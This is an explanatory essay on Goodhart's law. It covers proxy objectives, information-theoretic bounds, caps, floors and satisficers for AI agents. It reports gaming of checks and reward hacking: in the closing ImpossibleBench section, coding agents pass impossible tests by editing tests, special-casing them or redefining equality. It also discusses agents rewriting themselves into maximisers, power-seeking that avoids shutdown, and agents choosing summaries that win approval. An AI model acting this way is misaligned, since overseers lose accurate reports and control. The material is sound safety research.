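If one fact is too weak, the designers could supply more. When the agent turns to the fences, they could tell it that the default beats that policy too, and do the same for each policy it tries next.

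In the worked example, this works after surprisingly few exclusions. Suppose the agent has a large supply of policies with a V of 2.9 and independent errors. The default's expected U is 1.75 after the designers exclude the proxy maximiser. It rises to about 2.41 when they also exclude one runner-up, to 2.79 with two and to 3.04 with three. The last figure exceeds 2.9, so the agent chooses the default.

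But the agent stops because it has concluded that the default must be very good, since the default keeps winning comparisons it should have lost. Its estimates of the remaining runners-up are as high as ever. The agent can reach this strange conclusion only because the example made it as unsure about the default as about everything else. Designers usually pick a default because they understand it, and an agent should need little evidence that doing nothing has a value of about zero.

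Suppose the agent knows that the default's error is zero. Each exclusion now removes one policy and changes no other score. The default stays at 0 and the next runner-up at 2.90, so the agent switches to the runner-up. It will choose the default only when the designers have excluded every policy with a V above 0. Even a toy agent that makes 20 yes-or-no choices has more than a million policies, and if half of them outscore the default, the designers need about half a million facts to exclude them.

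With a V of 2.9 and an error whose standard deviation is 1, the agent gives each runner-up only a 0.2% chance of being worse than the default. A person who saw ten such policies fail in a row would decide that something was wrong with the whole approach. The agent treats the errors as independent, so after ten failures it still gives the eleventh policy a 0.2% chance of failing.

The search might end early by luck if some of the high-scoring policies are good. Igel and Toussaint show that when n of N options are good and could be anywhere, it takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) tries on average to find the first good one. If a million policies tie on V and a thousand of them are good, the agent tries about a thousand policies on average before it reaches a good one. That may be acceptable if the designers can judge each proposal on paper, but if they can recognise a failure only after the agent has acted,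 they may not get a second try.

A list of failures is therefore a poor substitute for a belief about what the failures have in common. The commenter tentatively suggested giving the agent such a belief directly, namely that the default beats any policy that does "too well" on V.

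## How much must a proxy reveal before it can be maximised safely?

Instead of listing failures, designers could put more of what they want into the proxy itself, until an agent can maximise it without doing harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a minimum for how much information this takes. They use the mutual information between the whole functions U and V, whereas the commenter on Armstrong's post was asking about mutual information between errors at different policies.

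### The model

In this model, U always lies between −1 and 1. Both U and V score outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist, in contrast to objectives that score the agent's actions directly, for example by how closely they match a human's. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because designers can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

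The designers fix V before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the exact probability of each outcome under each policy, and follows the policy that maximises the proxy. The measure of success is the expected value of U over everything that was uncertain at the start, including U itself, which is random in the model because the agent doesn't know it.

Suppose the designers describe their preferences U in a message of k bits, and the proxy V depends on U only through that message. The message contains at most k bits of information about U, and V can contain no more than the message, so the mutual information I(U; V) is at most k. If the designers teach the agent by comparing pairs of outcomes, each answer gives at most one bit. A proxy that must contain a million bits about U therefore requires at least a million comparisons.

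### Two uninformed baselines

The contemporary value is the highest expected U that someone can get by choosing a policy without knowing anything about U or the environment. A randomly initialised neural network is a typical uninformed policy. If it controlled a humanoid robot, the robot would fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was.

The primordial value is the highest expected U that results when an agent knows its environment but maximises an uninformed reward, one that carries no information about U or the environment. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random network would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero, because the vast majority of outcomes are worth almost nothing to the designers. They expect the contemporary value to be much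 higher.

The safety threshold, t, lies between the two baselines. Its lower limit, b, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of U when the agent maximises the best uninformed reward. Its upper limit is the contemporary value. An expected U below t counts as catastrophic.

Calling any performance below a threshold catastrophic is a loose use of the word, since a threshold just under the contemporary value would make a small loss catastrophic. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy define degrees of catastrophe, so a robot can do harm by knocking over a vase without causing a catastrophe. They compare the value of the future without the agent with the value of a simple sequence of states unrelated to what people want. In a small grid world, these values are about 7.8 and 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of the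 difference, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

### Theorem 1

An outcome's attainability is the chance that an agent trying its best to produce that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. Let a be the highest attainability of any outcome. Theorem 1 assumes that U's values at different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that U is independent of what the agent can attain. If the proxy maximiser's expected U is at least t, then

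I(U; V) ≥ (1/a) × KL(t ‖ b),

where KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities t and b:

KL(t ‖ b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and b = 0.01, the two terms are about 2.82 and −0.49, which add up to 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, V must carry at least 2.33 million bits about U, or roughly 0.3 megabytes.

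The requirement depends far more on attainability than on b. Making b a hundred times smaller raises the 2.33 bits only to 5.64, whereas making outcomes a hundred times harder to attain multiplies the whole requirement by a hundred.

### A proof with labelled outcomes

The reasoning is easiest to follow when each outcome is labelled safe or unsafe and the labels are independent. Marklund and colleagues use this case to count the bits needed to identify one safe outcome.

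Suppose N outcomes are labelled safe or unsafe, and someone who knows the labels picks one of the S safe outcomes at random. To anyone who doesn't know the labels, all N outcomes are equally likely to be the pick, so the pick's entropy is log₂ N. Learning the labels narrows the pick to the S safe outcomes and reduces its entropy to log₂ S. The mutual information between the labels and the pick is the difference, log₂(N/S), which is about 6.64 bits if one outcome in a hundred is safe.

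The theorem's 2.33 bits is lower because a threshold of 0.5 lets the agent fail half the time. Halving 6.64 gives 3.32, and the remaining terms in the formula subtract about one bit.

But one safe outcome is not enough, because the agent probably can't attain it. V has to rank many outcomes, so that the agent can go down the ranking until it reaches one it can attain. If each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will go through a million outcomes on average.

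To turn this into a bound, let U be 1 for safe outcomes and 0 for unsafe ones, and let qᵢ be the probability that the i-th outcome in V's ranking is safe.

- The agent ends up at any given position with a probability of at most one in a million. Its expected U is therefore an average of the qᵢ in which no position has a weight above one in a million. For this average to reach 0.5, the million positions with the highest qᵢ must average at least 0.5.
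- An outcome that someone picks without knowing the labels is safe with a probability of 0.01. Raising this to qᵢ takes at least KL(qᵢ ‖ 0.01) bits about U. Because the labels are independent, the requirements at different positions add up.
- KL(q ‖ 0.01) curves upwards as q moves away from 0.01, so uneven values of qᵢ cost more than even ones. The cheapest plan makes all million of them exactly 0.5, at 2.33 bits each.

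The general proof works the same way for values between −1 and 1, except that negative values are set to zero and the average of the resulting values replaces the 0.01. Theorem 1 replaces that average with b, which is never smaller. In the labelled case b would be about 0.06 instead of 0.01, so the proof gives a stronger bound than the theorem.

The proof can also be run in reverse to find the highest expected U that a given number of bits allows. For the labelled case with an attainability of one in a million, the limits are:

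| Bits that V carries about U | Highest possible expected U |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.28 |
| 2,330,000 | 0.50 |

A thousand bits hardly improve on the 0.01 that the agent would achieve with an uninformed reward. The limit then rises smoothly, and 2.33 million bits is significant only because the designers chose 0.5 as their threshold.

### Is the requirement prohibitive?

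A file of 0.3 megabytes is smaller than many photographs. Even with an attainability of one in a billion, the requirement is about 290 megabytes, which is a lot for human raters to provide but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues call the amount prohibitively large, so they must assume that identifying a single safe outcome takes far more than a few bits.

The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software running an energy grid. An outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, and the proxy combines the number of outages with results from periodic simulation tests. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it today. The agent preserves this value by doing nothing, and it would probably do little damage by acting at random, because even getting a code change accepted takes some competence.

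By one rough estimate, specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data. A contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would bring the total to millions or billions of terabytes.

The weak step in the argument is the estimate of terabytes. Writing out one particular record may take that much, but in the labelled case only the bits needed to identify some safe record count. If half of all possible records were safe, one bit would be enough, however long the records were. The answer would be a terabyte only if almost every bit of the record mattered to safety.

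Suppose instead that 99.9% of a one-terabyte record could take any value without making the outcome unsafe, because it holds things like timestamps and sensor noise. Identifying a safe record would then take a gigabyte, and a plan covering a million of them would take about 500 terabytes at a threshold of 0.5, which is still enormous. But if safety depended on only a thousand bits of the record, the plan would take about 62 megabytes. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on how much of the record people care about, which the paper does not estimate.

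Theorem 1 gives a large figure per outcome only if disordered outcomes are almost exactly worthless. If the primordial value were zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, b would be 0.0005 and KL(0.5 ‖ b) only about 4.5 bits, however rare the safe outcomes were. The labelled case avoids this by giving every unsafe outcome a value of zero. The theorem sets only a minimum, so a safe proxy might still need a lot of information when the figure is small, but the theorem can't establish that it does.

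It is also unclear how well the model describes current systems. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development. But they concede that developers often stop training early and deploy a system with frozen parameters, which does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective. They leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

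### Generalising from one outcome to another

If values are independent, an agent cannot generalise from one to another. The designers could love one record of the grid and hate another that differs by a single timestamp, and knowing their opinion of the first would tell the agent nothing about their opinion of the second. Assuming independence is as extreme as assuming a completely generic W.

Theorem 2 partly addresses this. It assumes that the outcomes are divided into cells, that U is constant within each cell and independent between cells, and that the agent knows the cell boundaries. The bound has the same form, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, meaning the chance that the agent could reach at least one outcome in that cell.

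Whether this helps the designers depends on how outcomes within a cell are related. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If their attainabilities are independent, there is about a 63% chance that the agent can reach at least one of them, and the requirement drops from 2.33 million bits to fewer than four. If the outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the requirement doesn't drop.

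Marklund and colleagues argue for the second possibility in the coding example, reasoning that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. But their argument requires the outcomes to be attainable in exactly the same environments, which is a stronger condition than equal probability. An agent that can produce one pattern of sensor noise must then be able to produce every other pattern in the cell. A real agent can keep a grid running without controlling the noise, so the cell is far more attainable than any exact record in it.

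Some cells may be very easy to reach. If one cell is "the grid runs much as it does today", the agent can probably reach it by doing nothing. An attainability of 0.9 would reduce the bound to about 2.6 bits, because the designers would have little need for a contingency plan.

This doesn't make the coding agent safe, because Theorem 2 takes the cell boundaries as given. Deciding which records count as "much as today" is a large part of what the designers can't write down. An agent could meet a crude definition, such as no outages and all tests passed, while letting the equipment wear out. The theorem doesn't count the bits needed to draw the boundaries, and these may well outnumber the bits it does count.

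### Are good outcomes easier to attain?

Theorem 1's other assumption is only that U is independent of the set of results the agent could bring about, so good outcomes must be no more attainable in general than bad ones. Which policy leads to which result may still depend on U, so doing nothing can lead to a good outcome. If U were independent of the whole environment, an uninformed policy would do no better than an uninformed reward, and there would be no gap in which to place a safety threshold.

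In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues give three reasons why the future that would occur without the agent usually carries information about what people want. People have already improved the world, they will go on improving it, and evolution has fitted their desires to what the Earth provides, such as oxygen. All three also give an agent reason to expect that good outcomes are achievable. For example, a working power grid is easier to have next year if there is one today.

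A sufficiently powerful agent might not need such a head start. But if it could bring about almost any outcome, attainability would be close to one, and the designers would need to identify only one safe outcome. The bound is therefore highest for an agent that knows exactly what it can do but can attain only a tiny, unpredictable share of outcomes. Agents acting in a complicated world may be in this position, but greater power does not by itself raise the bound.

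### Enough bits may still not be enough

Nobody else seems to have published a reply to these theorems, but Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study a similar question without assuming that values are independent. They measure the proxy's quality by how often it disagrees with U on randomly chosen states of the world, with both functions on a scale from 0 to 1.

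In one railway example, an agent controls two switches, which gives four possible states. The humans value three of these at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains crash, at 0. A proxy can match the first three values exactly but give the crash a 1. An agent that optimises this proxy hard enough will cause the crash.

The same trick works with any number of states. If U is not constant and never reaches 1, a proxy with one wrong value can drive U to its minimum in the limit of strong optimisation. With twenty switches, that is one error in more than a million states. If U takes at least three different values and equals 1 in some states, then to drive U to its minimum the proxy must be wrong about all of those states and one of the worst states. So if U equals 1 in 100 states, it takes at least 101 errors to drive U to its minimum.

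A proxy with one error can carry almost all the information about U and still be disastrous to maximise, so meeting Theorem 1's minimum does not guarantee that a proxy is safe. But Cross and colleagues show only that some proxy with one error is catastrophic, not that a typical one is, and they assume the agent can reach every state. Theorem 1 covers every proxy with too few bits, though only under its assumptions about U.

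### A little optimisation with few bits

Designers who can provide only a few bits of information can still get some use out of a proxy if the agent doesn't maximise it. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, addresses this case.

The agent starts from a base distribution that gives equal probability to every uninformed policy with the highest expected U. It then chooses new probabilities to make

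λ × (expected V) − (KL divergence from the base distribution)

as large as possible. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At zero, the agent keeps to the base distribution and gets the contemporary value. As λ rises, the agent multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λV), and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

For any K above zero, however small, there is some V with I(U; V) of at most K, and some λ above zero, that together give a higher expected U than the contemporary value. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that policies in the base distribution differ in U.

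For the proof, Marklund and colleagues take V to be a small multiple of U plus independent random noise. Shrinking the multiple reduces the information in V, but V is still slightly higher on average for better policies. At λ = 0, expected U rises at a rate equal to the multiple times the average variance of U among the base policies. This rate is positive if the policies can differ in U at all, so a small enough amount of optimisation for V must raise expected U.

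A hypothetical example shows why a large push can do the opposite. Suppose the agent has 1,001 policies. Of these, 500 have V = 0 and U = 0.4, another 500 have V = 1 and U = 0.6, and the last has V = 3 and U = 0. Nobody can tell the policies apart in advance, so the contemporary value is about 0.5.

| Optimisation pressure, λ | Chance of the worst policy | Expected U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
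| 1 | 1.1% | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.01 |

Expected V rises from row to row, so designers who watched only V would see no reason to stop at 1.5. Theorem 3 proves that a helpful level exists but does not show how to find it or estimate how much it would help. The proof also assumes an unusually favourable proxy, whose noise is unrelated to U. In practice, a proxy's errors may be worst where its scores are highest.

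The condition on the base policies excludes a common case. If doing nothing is better than every other uninformed policy, it is the only policy in the base distribution, and the agent will do nothing for every λ. The nail factory is probably like this, so its owners would need a wider base distribution than the one in the theorem.

### Learning what people want during operation

The contingency plan is so long because the designers must write it before anyone knows what the agent can attain. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent update V while it operates. The designers can give feedback on its behaviour, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the environment what people want.

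In the labelled case, an agent that already knows which outcomes it can attain needs to ask only about those. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, it would find a safe one after about 100 yes-or-no questions on average, instead of needing 2.33 million bits beforehand.

This approach assumes that someone can judge a proposed outcome correctly before the agent brings it about. A person can't read a terabyte of future logs, so the agent would have to summarise them, and an agent still pursuing a faulty V might choose the summary that wins approval. Manheim's warning about agents that choose the questions applies here too. Marklund and colleagues prove nothing about the approach and leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

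## What does a cap or a floor on the proxy rule out?

The belief that the commenter suggested covers a whole region of policies at once. The designers pick a level c and tell the agent that the default beats every policy whose V is above it:

U(π₀) > U(π) whenever V(π) > c.

Armstrong's original fact is the narrowest case, with c just below the highest V the agent can reach.

### From a warning to a cap

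An agent that accepts this warning and maximises expected U will never choose a policy with V above c, because the default is always better. Forbidding any V above c would rule out the same policies, so the warning works as a cap. The straight rods and the fence wire now both fail, and the agent gains nothing by searching for a high-scoring policy unlike either.

If the errors are independent and the agent knows what the default is worth, the warning changes no scores below the cap. Expected U still equals V there, and the agent takes the highest V the cap allows. The commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* suspected that the idea was only a complicated way of specifying a satisficer. That is nearly right, but the agent maximises up to the cap, whereas a satisficer would also accept lower scores.

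The warning can do more than a cap if the agent believes that similar policies fail together. The agent then also lowers its estimates for policies just under c, and may keep some distance from the limit. But if the agent is unsure of the default's value, the warning may lead it to decide that the default is excellent and never leave it, as can also happen when the designers exclude the runners-up one at a time.

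Armstrong's fact required the designers to make one comparison. The new warning requires them to know c, which contains most of the information they need, and to vouch for every policy above it, including policies nobody has thought of.

### Where should the cap go?

In the two-goods example (U = x + 2y, V = x, and x + y at most 20), U rises from 22 and reaches 30 when V = 10. It then falls at the same rate and drops below 22 once V exceeds 18.

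The warning is therefore true only if c is at least 18, and the strongest true version sets c to exactly 18. Given that version, the agent would raise x to 18 and let y fall to 2, for a U of 22, the same as the default. The warning would prevent a loss, but the agent would miss the whole possible gain of 8. Designers who wrongly claimed that everything above 12 was worse than the default would get a higher U of 28.

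The warning compares policies with the default, so it locates the break-even point rather than the turning point, where a good cap belongs. A cautious designer could instead base the cap on past experience. In the commenter's story, x had only ever varied between 1 and 4, and a cap of 4 gives a U of 24. That cap is safe but gives up three quarters of the possible gain.

The turning point also depends on the starting amount of y, the good that nobody had noticed. The table applies the same cap of 10 to different starting amounts, with x always starting at 2.

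| y at the start | U at the start | V at the turning point | U with a cap of 10 | Change in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 | +8 |
| 10 | 22 | 10 | 30 | +8 |
| 14 | 30 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 18 | 38 | 2 | 30 | −8 |

V looks the same in every row, so the designers can't use the proxy to determine which row they are in. The commenter thought a person could notice the process making them unhappy, but only because the person has access to the true objective, or at least to a better proxy than the one in use.

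### Finding the turning point by measuring U

An early experiment with language models directly measured something close to U. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a common method described by Marklund and colleagues, developers fit a neural network to people's choices between pairs of records and derive the proxy from that network. They then train the language model to score well on the proxy.

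Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used two simpler proxies to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One proxy measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of several other measures of the text's quality and diversity in place of the true objective.

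They first trained models to maximise each of two proxies separately. Both times, the measure standing in for the true objective U rose and then fell, and they called the value of the proxy V at the peak a proxy point. They also fitted a surface to the results for both proxies together. It peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate peaks, and using that pair as thresholds worked better. So a cap that suits one proxy by itself may be wrong once the agent is also pursuing a second.

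Moskovitz and colleagues then compared several ways to use these points. One version maximised the proxies but capped each at its proxy point. A second treated the points as floors, and a third as exact targets. In the second and third, the main objective was to stay close to the original model, so only the floors or targets pushed the proxies up.

The versions with floors and exact targets performed best, and the targets did slightly better by the end of training. The capped maximiser stayed within its caps but did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The floors worked because the model was trained to change as little as possible, which discouraged it from going far above them. A model that maximised V subject to the same floors would have gone past the peak.

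The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Lowering them by 10% made the model improve faster at first but level off at a lower quality. Raising them by 10% also gave worse results, because the model kept optimizing the proxies after they had stopped being useful.

Moskovitz and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary training and for the constrained methods using ten preliminary runs each. They also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run by periodically checking the substitute for U. This took much less computation, but they caution that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. They acknowledge that every method they tested needs some access to the true objective.

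Later work has not removed this need. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reuses the method as a baseline, this time with a learned reward model. The paper sets the threshold by training models to maximise the proxy and plotting the results against a "gold" model that represents the true objective. This is reasonable for a chatbot, where overshooting the peak produces a few bad replies. The owners in the nail example could not find their peak this way, because overshooting it could mean letting the agent use up the world's metal.

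### What can a band of V reveal about U?

Designers who cannot find the turning point might settle for an agent that picks at random among policies whose V falls within an acceptable band. How much we can infer about a policy's U from knowing that its V is in this band depends on I, the mutual information between U and V when one policy is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

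Let U lie between 0 and 1, and let P be the probability that the policy's V falls in a given band, such as between a floor and a cap. The average U inside the band then differs from the overall average by at most

√(I / 2P).

The proof takes three steps.

- Replace V with the answer to a yes-or-no question, "Is V in the band?" The answer depends only on V, so it carries at most I nats about U.
- The information in the answer equals an average of two KL divergences. Each measures how far one answer moves the distribution of U from its overall distribution. "Yes" has probability P and neither divergence can be negative, so the divergence for "yes" is at most I/P.
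- Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that two distributions with a KL divergence of K nats differ by at most √(K/2) in the probability they give to any event. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the same limit applies to the difference between their averages. Setting K to I/P gives the bound.

For a weak proxy with an I of 0.01 nats, the limits are:

| Share of policies in the band, P | Largest possible difference in average U |
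|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | No limit |

The formula gives 2.2 in the last row, but two averages between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1 anyway.

If the overall average of U is 0.4, a random policy from a band that contains half of all policies has an expected U between 0.3 and 0.5. With a weak proxy and a wide band, a satisficer that chooses at random from the band can do only slightly better or worse than a random policy. That is reassuring if random policies mostly do nothing, as with Marklund and colleagues' untrained robot that falls over and lies still, but not in a chemical plant, where a random setting of the valves may be a disaster.

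The bound gives no protection against an agent that maximises V up to a cap. Such an agent always chooses from the small set of policies with V just under the cap, where P is close to zero and the bound exceeds 1.

### When a thousandth of a bit matters

A simple case shows that a restriction on V can be useful even if V carries almost no information about U, so the objection about mutual information does not extend to every such restriction.

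Suppose the top 1 in 1,000 policies by V all have a U of 0, and each of the others has a U of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever its V. Without knowing a policy's V, we have almost exactly one bit of uncertainty about its U. Learning V removes that uncertainty for one policy in a thousand and leaves one bit for the rest, so U and V have about 0.001 bits of mutual information.

An agent that maximises the proxy V is still certain to get a U of 0. A cap that excludes the top thousandth raises its expected U to 0.5, even if the agent then takes the highest V that remains. So a cap can raise the chance of success from zero to one half even when the proxy is almost uninformative.

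The bound allows this, since its limit on the difference for the top thousandth is 0.59 and the actual difference is 0.50. Rearranging the formula shows that a difference of d in a band of probability P requires at least 2Pd² nats of mutual information, which shrinks as the band gets thinner. If the bad band held one policy in a million, a difference of 0.5 would require only half a millionth of a nat. Mutual information is an average over policies drawn at random, but a maximiser always goes to the same rare policies.

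The 0.001 bits also don't measure what the designers need to know. If they had no idea which of a thousand equal slices of V was bad, identifying it would take about ten bits. They might reasonably guess that the trouble is at the top, but they would still need to know how far down it reaches. The commenter's objection is correct if it refers to information about U at the policies the agent would actually choose.

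### Why a floor admits the maximiser

A floor on the proxy still allows the option with the highest proxy score, so anyone who relies on a floor for safety is relying on the agent to stop searching early, as Simon's house seller does.

Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to modify itself may not stop at its floor. His example is an agent content with an expected nine paperclips, which can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. If it has not reached that level yet, turning itself into a maximiser gives at least as high an expected V as remaining a satisficer, because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected V. If the direct plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier way to reach the floor. Armstrong concluded that, without very well-designed rules against this, people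 should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

The title is a stronger claim than the argument proves. With a floor, a satisficer can acceptably become a maximiser, but if it can reach the floor in some other way, it has no reason to prefer becoming a maximiser. One reader made this objection, and another gave a case in which the satisficer does have a reason to become one.

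In that case, Sally has a floor of nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and gets ten if she turns them down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is below her floor. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, and her expected prize would be exactly nine. She can therefore meet her floor only by rewriting herself, before the coin lands, so that she will turn down the nine.

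Sally needs to rewrite herself only because she judges each decision separately. An agent that chose a complete policy at the start would plan to refuse the nine, as a maximiser would. Here the floor is so high that only the best policy meets it. With a lower floor, several policies would pass, and the agent would need a separate rule to choose among them.

Other readers thought Armstrong had defined satisficing badly. An agent with only a floor on expected V would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. If its score for any outcome were capped at nine, it would value this gamble at almost nothing and refuse it. Armstrong regards such an agent as a maximiser with a bounded score. Once it has its paperclips, it can still raise its expected score a little by counting them repeatedly.

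One reader proposed combining a floor with a cap, so that the agent is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. A successor that maximised paperclips would overshoot that range, so the agent has a good reason not to create one. Armstrong replied that this was another bounded maximiser, and the two agreed that they were arguing about words. The cap still makes a practical difference, because it rules out an expected number above 11, which the floor alone allowed.

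A cap on V still leaves the agent free to choose how it reaches the band. Another reader worried that the simplest way to satisfy a goal is often to build a helper that gathers resources without limit, and that the helper may carry on after the first agent has stopped. The cap covers the helper only if V includes what the helper makes.

### Satisficers and power

In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli gave a more general reason to distrust satisficing. Turner and colleagues had already shown that, in worlds an agent can observe fully, most objectives have an optimal policy that keeps options open and keeps the agent running. Turner and Tadepalli extended this result beyond optimal agents to retargetable ones, which can include satisficers. An agent is retargetable, roughly, if changing its objective can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

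Suppose an agent can shut down at once, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of nine others. Ten different V scores are assigned to the ten outcomes at random, and the agent picks at random from the outcomes that meet its floor. No outcome has an advantage over another, so the agent shuts down one time in ten on average. This is true whether the floor admits three outcomes or only the best one, which makes the agent a maximiser. Adding a cap doesn't change the odds either.

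This kind of argument has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch theorems. It gives equal weight to every way of assigning the scores, but designers do not choose objectives at random. If they gave a high V to shutting down, the agent would often shut down. The result still shows that accepting less than the maximum does not, by itself, make an agent less likely to keep its options open. To do that, designers would also have to measure and restrict power or side effects.

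### Aspirations instead of maximisation

Another of Armstrong's readers hoped that several floors would be safer than one. People care about hundreds of things, and an agent that had to secure enough of many of them would find it harder to neglect the rest. Armstrong answered that several floors amount to one, because an agent can use the smallest margin by which it clears them as a single score and be satisfied whenever the expected score is above zero.

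Dima, Fischer and colleagues avoid the combined score in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). The user of their agent chooses several measures and specifies an aspiration set, which contains every acceptable combination of the measures' expected totals. In a shopping example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. Ten is both the floor and the cap for the fruit, and the cost is capped at ten euros. An agent that turned itself into a fruit maximiser would buy too much and miss the aspiration.

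The agent chooses one action at a time and always has an aspiration, which is a target for the expected total from the rest of the task. It first picks a candidate action that it favours on other grounds, such as caution. Suppose its aspiration is 8, the favoured action can lead to 6 at most, and another action can lead to 14. The agent takes the favoured action with probability three quarters and the other with probability one quarter, which averages 8. After it sees the result, it sets a new aspiration for the next step so that the average over all possible results still equals the original aspiration.

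Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure fulfils the initial aspiration in expectation whenever some policy can fulfil it and the agent starts from suitable reference policies. The proof assumes that the world is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and that the agent knows the world's probabilities. The computation needed to prepare for a task grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions.

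A limit on the average V does not rule out bad individual outcomes. In the two-goods example, the best aspiration is an expected V of 10. The agent can fulfil it by setting x to 10, which gives a U of 30. It can also toss a coin to set x to either 0 or 20, but then U is 20 either way, which is worse than the default. Every cap on expected V has this problem, including the one in the commenter's repair, unless the cap also applies to each outcome.

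Many policies fulfil the aspiration, and Dima and colleagues intend the agent to choose among them by criteria that favour conservative behaviour. A criterion against risky gambles, for example, would reject the coin toss. They describe these criteria as heuristic, and the proof does not cover them. The reply to Armstrong is right that an agent can pursue a target without any incentive to exceed it, but the agent's safety still depends on the target and on how it chooses among the ways to hit it.

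### Floors in language models

Recent methods for language models mostly use floors. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) cites Simon and presents SITAlign, which steers a model while it writes, without retraining it. SITAlign maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while staying close to the original model and keeping a second score, such as harmlessness, above a floor. For each word or part of a word, it considers ten candidates, estimates where each would lead, and gives the second score more weight when that score risks falling below the floor.

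The floor came from a preliminary test. A language model wrote 20 replies to each prompt in a set, and a reward model scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then judged the replies and rated over 90% of those scoring −12 or above as harmless. The paper takes this as evidence that reaching a high enough score is sufficient and maximising it is unnecessary.

In the main comparison, which set a floor on harmlessness, GPT-4 rated the replies against those of a baseline model. SITAlign met the floor, and its win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a rival method that maximises a weighted mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The rival was more harmless than SITAlign. When the floor was on humour instead, SITAlign's advantage in helpfulness was about 10%.

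These results support floors as a way to balance two goals, but they don't show that floors reduce the over-optimisation described by Goodhart's law. In the preliminary test, the share of harmless replies kept rising with the score, so there was no decline for a restriction to prevent. Nearly one in ten acceptable replies could still be harmful. The primary score also has no cap, and GPT-4 is itself a proxy for human judgement.

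Other work has made floors more dependable. Moskovitz and colleagues had noted that their kind of training guarantees only that the average of the successive policies converges, and the final policy might not. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap for training with minimum scores. This does not improve the score itself, and a model that reliably meets its floor is useful only if the score measures what the designers care about.

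### A floor that only cheating can meet

Programmers often set a floor for a coding agent by requiring its code to pass every test. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) examined what agents do when no honest solution can meet that floor. They took problems from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software), and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed a single expected answer, so that a function that should return 2 had to return 3. In the other they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it.

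This produced 103 puzzles and 349 repairs, each in both versions. The agents were told to follow the instructions over the tests and not to modify them. V is the number of tests passed, and U is whether the code does what the instructions ask. Any agent that passed every test must have cheated.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76% of the repairs with one altered answer and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered answer. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that a value counted as equal to any text. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. All eight models came out in 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

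The floor in these tasks is also the highest possible V, so a satisficer that meets it also maximises V. In the version with one altered answer, a cap one test lower would have allowed honest code. But on a task with correct tests, the same cap would require the code to have a bug. To set the cap properly, the programmers would have to know which tests were wrong, and then they could fix those tests instead.

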